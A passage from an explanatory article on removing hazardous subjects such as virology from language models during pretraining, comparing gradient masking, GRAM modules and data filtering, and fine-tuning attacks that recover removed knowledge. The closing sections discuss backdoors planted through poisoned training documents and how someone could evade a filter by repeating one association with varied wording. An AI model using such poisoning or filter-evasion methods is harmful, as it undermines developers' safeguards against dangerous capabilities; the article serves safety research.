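By this measure, the model retained less Spanish when masking missed 40% of the Spanish text than when filtering missed 1%. Leakage also fell as the team increased model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny by current standards. Masking slowed learning in English. By the end of training, the masked model was about as good at English as the model trained with the filter that missed 1% had been after 80% of its training.

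Some direct evidence supports absorption. When the team fed Spanish text to a trained model, the reserved parameters received much stronger updates than they did from English text. The other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The team suggests that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

Spanish is a favourable case because its vocabulary makes it easy to separate from English, and the missed stories closely resembled the labelled ones. The text a real filter misses may look quite different from the text it catches. If the labels covered English virology but missed German virology, a multilingual model might send some of the German material to the reserved part because it represents similar meanings in similar ways, but it might equally store much of that material elsewhere. None of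 the experiments labelled a subject in one language but not in another, so the Spanish results don't show which would happen.

The team's second test used naturally imperfect labels. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which also appears in articles that the classifier labelled as medicine or chemistry. Masking removed slightly more biology than deleting either the biology articles alone or those plus articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It also preserved more of those neighbouring subjects than the broader deletion. Its effect on general topics was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute. Undoing the masking took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology, the same as for the broader deletion. Undoing RMU took 13 million.

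### Several removable subjects in one model

A developer might want to give virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but not to the public. With filtering, this requires a separately trained model for each combination of subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which puts several removable modules in one model. The output of each affected layer is

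output = *E*₁(*h*) + the sum of *m*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ(*h*) over the added modules

where *h* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the general part and *E*ᵢ is the module for subject *i*. Setting *m*ᵢ to 0 switches that module off. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one model can run in 16 configurations.

Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says the general parameters are frozen while a module learns its subject. But in the main experiment with an 800-million-parameter model, the general parameters also learned from about half of the labelled batches. Letting them learn from some of these batches makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but leaves more knowledge of the subject in the model when the module is off.

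Roland and colleagues then removed half of the labels. They used GRAM to train the general part and every module on the unlabelled text, while the filter treated that text as harmless. They measured remaining knowledge with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match the tested model's accuracy in predicting text on the removed subjects. A lower ratio means better removal, and the ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

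GRAM was less affected by missing labels, but a ratio of 0.60 is far from complete removal, corresponding to only about a 1.7-fold slowdown, compared with the 7,000-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford reported for correctly labelled medicine. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Text on the four subjects made up about 1% of GRAM's training data, and general language skill accounts for much of a model's ability to predict a virology paper. The general data also included educational web pages, some of which presumably discussed virology.

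GRAM with complete labels performed much like filtering when tested on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well. However, the fine-tuning attack used only around half a million tokens per subject, so an attacker with more resources could probably recover more. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

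### How much missed text matters

At the same recall, a filter misses more harmful documents when the training data contains more of them. A filter with 99% recall misses 1,000 of 100,000 harmful documents, but 10,000 of a million. Larger models usually train on more text and can learn more from each example, so Shilov and colleagues argue that these models need more accurate filters.

That is compatible with evidence that filtering works better in larger models, because the two claims use different comparisons. The slowdown measures how far a filtered model lags behind an unfiltered one. As both grow, the filtered model can fall further behind the unfiltered one and still know more than a smaller filtered model. The medical filter slowed improvement on medical text but didn't stop it. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few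 examples that slip through. A large slowdown therefore doesn't guarantee that a model knows too little to be dangerous.

Shilov and colleagues support their argument with a 2025 study of poisoning attacks by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Such an attack can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

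The number of documents needed to plant a simple backdoor is weak evidence of how many missed documents would teach a model virology. An attacker can make every planted document repeat the same link between a rare trigger and a response, and ordinary text is unlikely to contradict it. Missed virology papers cover many different facts, and a model may see a given fact only once or twice. Some documents also teach more than others. Deep Ignorance found that fine-tuning on flagged web documents taught a model less than fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the benchmark's papers.

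Documents that a filter misses are more like data poisoning when they repeat one simple association. For instance, hundreds of pages might use the same code word for an ethnic group next to the same accusation, and a model could learn that link without broad knowledge of the subject. Someone trying to evade a filter could create this repetition deliberately, varying the surrounding text enough to avoid deduplication.
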